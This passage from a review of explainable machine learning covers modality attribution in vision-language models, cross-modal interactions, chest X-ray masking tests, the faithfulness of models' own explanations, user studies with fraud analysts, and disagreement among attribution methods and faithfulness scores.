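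Newer measurements disagree on how much more models rely on text than on images. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) uses a different measure and attributes about 55% of the contribution to text and 45% to images for BLIP, LLaVA and PaliGemma on the same kind of question. The two studies tested different models, but both included LLaVA-family models, so much of the gap probably comes from how each study defines a contribution.

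*When Language Overrules* (2025) looks instead at attention, the weights with which a model combines its tokens. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens received 54.4% of the attention, yet the paper's index of text dominance, which compares attention per token, was 33. Together, these figures imply roughly 40 image tokens for every text token. Here too, the result depends on whether attention is summed or averaged across tokens. Attention is also weak evidence of influence, because it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the score.

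A text share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its unit and method. It can still help compare two models, or one model before and after further training, if the analyst uses the same unit and method for both measurements.

### When only the combination matters

Even a well-defined share for each modality may not show how the modalities work together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a dataset of captioned pictures, many of which are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) repeats a well-known example, the phrase "love the way you smell today", which becomes an insult beside a picture of a skunk. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40% of the memes in the dataset's first evaluation sets were hateful only in combination, while 10% were hateful because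 of the picture or the text alone.

Suppose a model scores such a meme correctly, giving 1 to the pair and 0 to the picture or the caption alone. The table compares this model with one that adds up two separate signals. The interaction is v(both) − v(picture) − v(caption) + v(neither), where v is the model's score.

| | Only the pairing matters | Two separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 |
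| v(picture) | 0 | 0.5 |
| v(caption) | 0 | 0.5 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, so a moderator who saw only those would think the caption was objectionable in itself in both cases. The interaction shows the difference. With the first model, replacing the picture makes the meme harmless, while with the second it only halves the score. The dataset's creators included such replacements, which they call benign confounders, so that a model can't do well by using the picture or the text alone.

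Medical models may depend less often on interactions between their inputs. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) measured these interactions in models that predict survival for patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The models used microscope images of the tumour and the activity of 12,778 genes. Across four designs, the images contributed about 40%, the genes about 55% and the interaction only 3.0% to 4.8%. The interaction was small even in a design that multiplies the two inputs together. For models like these, explaining the images and the genes separately would lose little. But the study had only 575 patients, and each input passed through its own network before the models combined them, which may have removed some interactions.

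The percentages also depend on how the interaction is counted. Swift and colleagues' printed formulas halve the interaction term and use it alongside Shapley values that already include it. For the meme, this gives 0.5 each to the picture, the caption and the interaction, so the interaction is a third of the total. Yet Swift and colleagues report an interaction share of 99.7% for an artificial test in which only the combination mattered, so their software presumably subtracts the interaction from the Shapley values first. For small interactions, the two calculations differ by a factor of about two.

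Question answering may depend more on the combination of image and text. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates the information a model takes from the text alone, the image alone and the combination of the two. On three benchmarks, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL took almost nothing from the image alone, 0.25 to 0.62 from the combination and 0.55 to 0.89 from the text alone. The near-zero figure for images doesn't necessarily mean the models ignored them, since a picture rarely determines an answer without the question.

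### What interactions cost to calculate

The calculation takes little computing time for whole modalities, because even five modalities have only 32 combinations. Swift and colleagues explained the model's predictions for all 575 patients in about three minutes. When they tried to measure interactions for individual patches of the tumour images, they needed more than 50,000 model runs per patient and gave up.

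*MultiSHAP* (2025) uses sampling to estimate the interaction between each image patch and each text token. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 196 patches, so 50 text tokens give 9,800 pairs. Each estimate averages a difference calculated from four model outputs over many subsets of the other 244 patches and tokens. With 100 subsets per pair, one case requires about 3.9 million outputs, unless the software reuses outputs for several pairs.

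Examining pairs of features may not be enough when the input has three modalities. If a shadow on a scan affects the model's output only for a smoker with a high white-cell count, the analyst has to examine triples to see that the effect depends on all three facts. Those 246 features form about 2.5 million triples.

### Removing a modality

All these calculations require the model's output when a modality is absent. MM-SHAP blacks out image patches and replaces words with a mask token, while Pollard and Wray use black frames and blank text. Hospitals don't produce completely black X-rays, so, as with the impossible rows in tables, the model's output for such an input may have little to do with how it processes real ones.

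The choice of replacement for a missing modality can change the conclusion. In one model, Swift and colleagues measured an interaction of 3.0% when they replaced the modality with its average, 3.5% when they used another patient's data, and 12.1% when they used zeros. Most of the 12.1% comes from the zeros rather than from how the model handles real patients' data.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a finding was present after removing or replacing the X-ray in several ways. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions. With random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, it never answered "yes". Gemma-4-26B refused to answer without an image, and its usual reply to the cat was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Refusing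 is sensible, but it gives an explainer no probability to use as v(text), the model's output from the text alone. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the image's Shapley value would depend on how the analyst removed the image.

In real records, a scan, like a creatinine test, may be missing because the patient seemed healthy, and the notes will then usually be reassuring too. If explanation software deletes a sick patient's scan, the letter still shows that the doctor was worried enough to order it. The model then receives a combination of inputs that was rare or absent in its training data.

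Suppose a model has learned from real records that the risk of a serious illness is 5% for patients without a scan and averages 30% for patients with one. For a patient whose scan looks fairly normal, it predicts 20%. If the explainer removes the scan, the prediction falls to 5%, so the scan appears to have raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points. If the explainer instead substitutes other patients' scans, the average prediction is 30%, so the scan appears to have lowered the predicted risk by 10 points. A chart labelled "scan" could therefore show either the effect of what the scan showed, which the second comparison measures, or mostly the effect of the doctor's decision to order it, which the first measures.

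### Chest X-rays with text

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the models' use of images with radiologists' markings. Their inputs were an X-ray and a yes-or-no question, without notes or laboratory values. They kept the question fixed and changed the X-ray in two main ways:

- They swapped in another patient's X-ray, with either the same correct answer or the opposite one. A model that looks for the finding should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.
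- They blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding, or a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest.

The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that changed. RAD-DINO is a classifier that receives only the image, and its accuracy was measured only on questions about whether a finding is present.

| Model | Accuracy | Swap, same answer | Swap, opposite answer | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
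|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. The other models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same after the X-ray was swapped for one that should have reversed them. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because a language model that never received an X-ray scored 55.3%, more than LLaVA-Med-7B. On the questions where the finding was always present, the language model scored 91.8%, mostly by answering "yes".

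The models were also no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it did not, so their confidence could not be used to identify those answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%.

The RAD-DINO classifier's only input is the image, yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. A small effect in the masking test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the image. The model may find evidence elsewhere in the X-ray, and some images had a second marked region that stayed visible. The swaps are better evidence of whether a model uses the image at all, and the masks are better evidence of which parts it uses.

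Adding real clinical text seems to weaken the image's influence further. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) pairs X-rays with the clinical histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. In every model tested, changing the history hurt performance more than changing the X-ray. When researchers replaced the X-ray and kept the history, MedGemma's accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

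*ModaLens* (2026) reports a related test with radiology reports, using 3,199 pairs of cases and 14 questions about each. MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often after an image swap when it also had the report. Blocking the model's access to the report from an early layer onwards raised its sensitivity to the image towards the level without a report. Relying on the report can be reasonable, because the report may already contain the answer, but it is a fault if the hospital wants the model to check the report independently.

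### Explanations in the model's own words

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in a sentence, such as "the heart is enlarged and the patient reports breathlessness". This avoids the problem of units and is much easier to read than a matrix of patches and words. But the sentence is another output of the model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. If LLaVA-Med-7B justified a "yes" by describing a shadow in the left lung, the description might match the X-ray, but it could not be the reason for the answer, because the model's answer never changes. A correct answer can also come with flawed reasoning. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this was true of more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers on clinical image questions, with the flaws most often in its reasoning about the image.

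Faithfulness therefore needs its own test. One approach is to add a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is A", and check whether the model switches to A without mentioning the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that tests of this kind gave scores of 0% or 100% on open questions, where it is hard to judge whether an answer's meaning has changed. For example, after one edit, a model changed a horse's location from "on the sidewalk" to a "city intersection", which could be the same place.

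Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word and image patch contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is 1 if the contributions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On the caption tests, three of the four models scored below zero. All four relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it, and the text's share of the contributions was 1 to 30 percentage points lower in the explanations. A reader of such an explanation would overestimate how much the image had influenced the answer. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest was the most consistent, so the size of the gap may differ in current models. Like other Shapley values, CC-SHAP depends on the choice of patches and masks, and a high score shows only that the answer and the explanation drew on the same inputs.

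## Whether explanations help people do real work

A faithful, stable explanation may still not help the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers need to give people a task, show some only the model's prediction and others the prediction with an explanation, and compare their performance. Comparing people who have both the prediction and the explanation with people who have neither isn't enough, because the prediction alone could account for the entire gain.

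Few researchers test whether explanations help people do real work. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They report that 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with people. These percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own reading in 22 of 25 spot checks. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language conference, about one in five papers included a user study. The count left out research on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

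Fraud review is unusual because researchers have tested explanations on it three times, each time with professional analysts among the participants. All three studies had co-authors from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

### Fraud review with a balanced sample

When a customer orders from an online shop, a model scores the risk that the payment is fraudulent. The shop automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts decide most of the cases in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help these analysts, using a shop's own model and 1,300 past transactions.

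Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, worked through the transactions in three stages. In the first, they saw only each transaction's details, such as the shipping address and billing email. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, they also saw an explanation from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

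| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
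| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |

Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst could get 50% right by guessing. When the analysts saw the model's score without an explanation, they did hardly better than that. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score misled them because every transaction came from the range where the model was uncertain. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but the analysts were still most accurate, though also slowest, without any help from the model.

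The gain from explanations was not statistically significant. The only significant difference in accuracy was the drop from details only to details and score, and that result depended on a lenient threshold (p = 0.08, with a cutoff of 0.10).

After each explained case, the analysts rated the explanation. They gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide faster, probably because its explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in 90% of them, and across the whole experiment LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter got the most positive ratings. Consistent with these ratings, the analysts were fastest with TreeInterpreter and slowest with LIME. However, they were least accurate with TreeInterpreter, although the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

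The balanced sample makes these comparisons hard to apply to the shop, where only about 15% of the orders that analysts normally review are fraudulent. If analysts caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate orders at that rate, their accuracy with details only would be 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × (100% − 15.7%) = 77.0%. It would be 72.1% with the score, 79.5% with SHAP and 80.5% with LIME. Accuracy would then be higher with the explanations than with details only, the reverse of the result on the balanced sample. Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real rate, because an analyst who approved every order would score 85% without catching any fraud.

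### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same shop, the same model and the same three analysts, using transactions that the analysts had not seen before. They made five main changes:

- They kept the real fraud rate of 15%.
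- They let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They assumed that the senior colleague would decide correctly, at a cost in time.
- They measured decisions by the money lost through mistakes.
- They raised the number of transactions to 500 in every condition.
- They added two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed features picked at random. The other listed details that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address.

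The placebos control for an effect that the first experiment could not. If analysts slow down and look more carefully whenever they see a list of reasons, any list might improve their decisions. Researchers can attribute an improvement to an explanation's content only if real explanations help more than random ones.

### What a wrong decision costs

The researchers' measure of money lost is the percent dollar regret, or PDR. It is the revenue that mistakes cost the shop, divided by the revenue from perfect decisions:

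PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ) · v + Σ α · v ] / Σ (1 + λ) · v

In this formula, v is the value of an order. The first sum covers legitimate orders that the analyst rejected, the second covers frauds that the analyst approved, and the sum in the denominator covers all legitimate orders. The customer's future business is worth λ times the order's value, β is the probability that a rejection loses the sale, and δ is the probability that it loses the customer. A missed fraud costs α times the order's value, where α accounts for the refund, the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

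Suppose an analyst handles three orders. She correctly approves a legitimate order of $900, wrongly rejects a legitimate order of $100 and wrongly approves a fraudulent one of $50. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the rejected order costs (0.5 + 0.2 × 1) × 100 = $70. If α is 3, the missed fraud costs 3 × 50 = $150. Perfect decisions would have earned (1 + 1) × 1,000 = $2,000, so the PDR is 220/2,000 = 11%. The two mistakes lower accuracy equally, but the missed fraud adds more than twice as much to the PDR as the rejected order, even though it was half the size.

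The formula adds the cost of a missed fraud to the losses, so α has to be positive. With α = −3 in the example, the PDR would be (70 − 150)/2,000 = −4%, as if the shop had made money by approving a fraud.

### No gain over the score alone

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (PDR) | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
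| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The analysts lost the least money with the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues found no reliable difference in PDR between having the score and not having it. The score mainly saved time, cutting the average decision from 79 to 51 seconds. Adding real explanations lengthened the average decision by 6 to 16 seconds, with no measurable benefit. Over 500 transactions, that is about 50 minutes to more than two hours of extra work.

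The analysts performed about as well with six randomly picked features as with six picked by SHAP, and their PDR and time were slightly better with the random features than with any real explanation method. This is hard to explain if they were learning from the real explanations. They may have glanced at the list and then relied on the transaction details, as they do every day.

The analysts were most accurate with LIME (83.2%), but they also lost the most revenue with it (11.6%). A company that compared the seven conditions only by accuracy would therefore have chosen the one with the largest loss of revenue.

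The analysts also caught fewer frauds in every condition that showed a list of features, whether the list was real or a placebo. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so a fall in the share caught from 49% to 39% means roughly eight more missed cases. Most of these falls could individually be due to chance, but the share fell in all five conditions.

One possible reason is the order of the stages. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions, so they randomly assigned the transactions instead. Every analyst saw the details first, then the score, then the explanations, one method after another. By the end, the analysts may have been tired or bored, which would make them catch fewer frauds and might slow their decisions. Practice would instead make the later stages faster. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect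 of the explanations. However, the placebos came in the same late stage as the real methods, so they are a fairer comparison than the score.

The setting also made it hard for any explanation to help. The model's scores run from 0 to 1,000, and the shop automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Most of the orders that reach an analyst therefore have scores in a narrow band, where the model's evidence is mixed. An explanation for a score of 560 lists some reasons to suspect the order and some not to, and the analyst can already see most of them on the screen.

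Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one, and say that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But the 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score was not significant, so neither study showed a benefit from explanations over the score. Their results differ more on the effect of the score itself. When analysts could see it, accuracy fell by 11 points in the balanced sample and rose by 5.6 points at the real fraud rate.

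### More confidence without more accuracy

Three analysts at one shop are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose fast estimators for eight variants of the Shapley value were described earlier, also tested the variants with 37 participants, who made 3,735 decisions on five datasets: card payments, German Credit, Adult, home-equity loans and health risks in pregnancy.

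Participants saw the model's score and the raw data for each case, usually with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The software varied the kind of Shapley value at random but kept the same screen design. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

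The table shows odds ratios, adjusted for differences between people, datasets and cases. A ratio above 1 means the outcome became more likely. Correct decisions and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
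| Column average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Only cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Several explanation variants clearly increased participants' confidence, but none reliably improved their decisions. Suppose a participant reports strong confidence in half of her decisions when she has no explanation. With a variant that has an odds ratio of 1.58 for strong confidence, that share would rise to about 61%. Her accuracy would hardly change, because the same variant has an odds ratio of 0.99 for correct decisions.

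The accuracy figures are not precise enough to rule out a small effect in either direction. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, the results for the conditional variant are compatible with an accuracy of anywhere from about 73% to 85% with one. Participants' accuracy depended far more on whether the model's score was right. They were much more likely to be wrong when the score was wrong, so the explanations evidently did not make them good at judging when to overrule the model.

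Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, which means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. The worry is reasonable where confidence affects what people do next. An analyst who feels sure won't escalate an order, and a doctor who feels sure may not ask for a second opinion. But people can be more confident without over-relying on the model. To demonstrate over-reliance, a study would need to find that people follow the model's wrong predictions more often when those predictions come with explanations, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

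The researchers also checked whether common automatic scores for explanations predicted participants' reactions. One score measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain as features are removed in order of importance. Another measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and a third measures how few features carry most of the attribution. None of these scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence among participants. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although developers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The variant in the last row of the table produced the most concentrated explanations, and participants tended to find it confusing.

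The automatic scores can still be useful. Clarity and confidence are opinions, and a score designed to measure faithfulness can do so without predicting anyone's opinion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such scores for debugging. But a team can't assume that the explanation with the best score will be easier for its analysts to understand.

Most participants were also not doing their own jobs. Only five were professional fraud analysts, and only one dataset came from payments. For any given dataset, at most about 38% of the participants claimed to know the field. The professionals worked faster than the others in typical cases but were no more accurate, perhaps because fraud experience doesn't help much in guessing someone's income from the Adult data.

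### Experts who did better with explanations

Experts have done better with explanations in other kinds of work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports this result from two randomized experiments on visual inspection, which compared explainable AI with an opaque score from the model. In one, factory workers checked images of electronic products for defects. In the other, radiologists decided whether a chest X-ray showed a lung lesion.

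These experiments meet the main requirements for a test of usefulness. The participants were experts doing a version of their own task, and the comparison group had the model's score, so the prediction alone can't account for the difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to the conditions, which avoids the problem of a fixed order.

Another well-known positive result is less conclusive. In 2018, Lundberg and other co-authors gave five anaesthetists records from past operations and asked them to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The doctors did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, no doctor received the prediction without the explanation. The improvement may therefore have come from the prediction alone. In the balanced experiment, the fraud analysts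 were faster with SHAP than with details only, but they were about as fast with the score and no explanation.

Visual inspection differs from fraud review in ways that could explain the results. A defect or a lesion is visible in the image, so an expert can look where an explanation points and judge what is there. Suppose a model gives a circuit board a high probability of being defective because of a bright reflection. A worker who has only the score may search the whole board, find nothing and reject it to be safe. If an explanation marks the reflection, she can quickly see the mistake and approve the board.

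A fraud analyst can't tell from an explanation whether a transaction is fraudulent. The explanation may show that a new shipping address raised the risk, and she can confirm that the address is new, but she had probably noticed that already. It doesn't show whether the customer has moved or a thief has stolen the card. She would still have to phone the customer to find out, and the explanation wouldn't save her any time on the call.

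If this account is right, explanations help most when they direct an expert to evidence she might have missed and can quickly verify. It would also mean that image explanations are not always useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found. The map doesn't help her decide what the lesion is or what to do about it.

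The account is still a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the number of participants, the accuracy of the models and the mix of easy and hard cases. The gain in radiology may also depend on the network and the explanation method. In tests by Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on lung lesions, so a hospital with a different system can't count on the same improvement.

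### What practitioners say

People who use explanation methods tend to be more positive about them than the fraud experiments would suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used a post hoc method. Fifteen (44%) said it had helped significantly towards their goals, and 11 (32%) said moderately. Only one said it had not helped at all.

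The same people were much less sure about the quality of the explanations. Fifteen (44%) said that they had not known how to check it, and just as many had found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. The respondents could give several answers when asked how they had evaluated correctness:

| Method of evaluation | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44% |
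| Sanity checks for the problem | 38% |
| A quantitative measure | 35% |
| A study with users | 12% |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 15% |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 9% |

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge has the same weakness as comparing a saliency map with a radiologist's outline. If the model relies on a shortcut, an explanation that accurately shows this will fail the test because it disagrees with the expert. The five people who trusted their explanations because they matched expectations were applying the same test, with their own expectations in place of expert knowledge. About half of the participants had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, compared with 29% who had chosen one because rigorous research supported it.

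Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors in which some data scientists misread and misused their explanation tools while speaking well of them. When a missing test result has been filled in, for example, a user could easily take its SHAP value of zero to mean that the result was normal.

The survey has a selection problem, which the paper acknowledges: people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. The sample is also small and mostly academic, with 71% of respondents at universities and 18% in industry. These figures exclude nine people who had used only models simple enough to read directly. Seven of the nine said their approach had helped significantly, a higher share than in the main group, but nine people are too few for a reliable comparison.

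Still, the survey and the fraud experiments are compatible, because they concern different uses of explanations. The survey respondents' most common goals were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug a model, and their most common audience was other machine learning specialists. A developer has days to study a model and can test each suspicion that an explanation raises, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they edited X-rays to see whether the COVID-19 model relied on the markers. A fraud analyst has about a minute per order and can't change the model. Explanations could therefore be very useful to the developer even if they don't help the analyst at all.

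The three goals also differ in how well respondents can judge their success. A developer who finds and fixes a bug can measure the improvement in the model's predictions. Someone who set out to increase trust may have succeeded and still done harm, if the trust wasn't warranted. Participants in the study of eight Shapley variants became more confident without becoming more accurate, and many of them might have said in a survey that the explanations helped. Only four of the 34 respondents had run a study with users, so for most of these projects the claim that the explanation helped probably rests on the respondent's own impression.

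## How to test an explanation method on one's own data

Many practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. This is hard to do on real data because nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model's prediction. A team can compare methods, score them automatically, or build tests with known answers.

### Methods that disagree

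Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

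The researchers turned these descriptions into measures of agreement. Suppose LIME's three largest attributions are, in order, debt, income and age, and SHAP's are debt, age and late payments. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 67%. Only debt has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 33%.

Explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, with 20 features, than on a version of COMPAS with seven. They disagreed even more on news articles, where rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods. Chance overlap explains part of this pattern. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven features share 71% of their features on average and always share at least 60%. Lists drawn from 20 features share 25% on average. Methods can therefore appear to agree on a small teaching dataset just because it has few features.

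Some disagreements between methods come from how they are defined. In a linear model, the gradient for income is its coefficient w, while its SHAP value is w · (x − E[x]). An applicant with an average income therefore has a SHAP value of zero for income, but the same gradient as everyone else. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in income and the SHAP value compares this applicant with the average one. The COMPAS experiments showed a similar division. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

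Data scientists have few good ways to decide what to do when explanation methods disagree. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people described how they handle this at work. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people.

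### Scores that disagree

Automatic faithfulness scores can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any one of three common scores can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two scores. Two of the three are easy to calculate by hand. Sufficiency is how far the model's output falls when the model receives only the features the explanation selects, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls without those features, so a large fall is good.

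Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.80 from an applicant's late payments, credit score and debt. One explanation selects late payments and another selects debt.

| Selected feature | Output with only this feature | Output without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

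Late payments rank highest on sufficiency, but debt ranks highest on comprehensiveness. The credit score repeats much of the information in the late payments, so the model still works fairly well without them. Such conflicts are likely to be common when features are correlated.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 scores for images and three-dimensional data, to test whether the scores agree on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the scores usually agreed about Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients. For four other methods, including DeepLIFT, the scores passed this test in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% for random rankings. The amount of disagreement varied little with the dataset or network.

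Agreement between scores can be misleading too. The three LATEC scores for complexity, which are meant to measure how concise an explanation is, agreed almost perfectly. Yet they rated Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than scattered dots, because they count each pixel independently of its neighbours. Klein and colleagues suspect that this approach works for the small images on which researchers first presented the scores, such as MNIST, but fails on larger ones. Scores developed on a teaching dataset can therefore fail to carry over, just as explanation methods can.

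Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *DocXEval*, which tests explanations of models that read documents, two faithfulness scores had no correlation with the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that readers can't reliably compare results across studies because the settings differ too much, including the values that replace removed pixels. Neither paper repeats the LATEC measurement, so they don't show whether disagreement has become more or less common.

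*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises teams to use several scores and report where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues also ask what the explanation claims. American lenders, for example, must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender needs something like sufficiency to check whether those reasons were enough to produce the refusal, and something like comprehensiveness to check whether the refusal depended on them. An average of the two scores would not show either.

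### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid having to choose a score if they build the model themselves and know what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and paired them with artificial data. The table shows the mean squared error of five explanation methods on four of these networks. In the "conflicting" network, some features cancel the effect of others. In the "interacting" network, the value of a categorical feature determines the weight of a numerical one.

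| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting | Interacting | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table got the weighted sum right, so a tutorial that used only this network would show no difference between them. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so Kernel SHAP's larger errors probably come from too few samples rather than from the definition of a Shapley value.

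The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One network had features that could not affect its prediction, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them large attributions because it applied a correction at the wrong stage of the calculation. When Lee and colleagues moved the correction to the right stage, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

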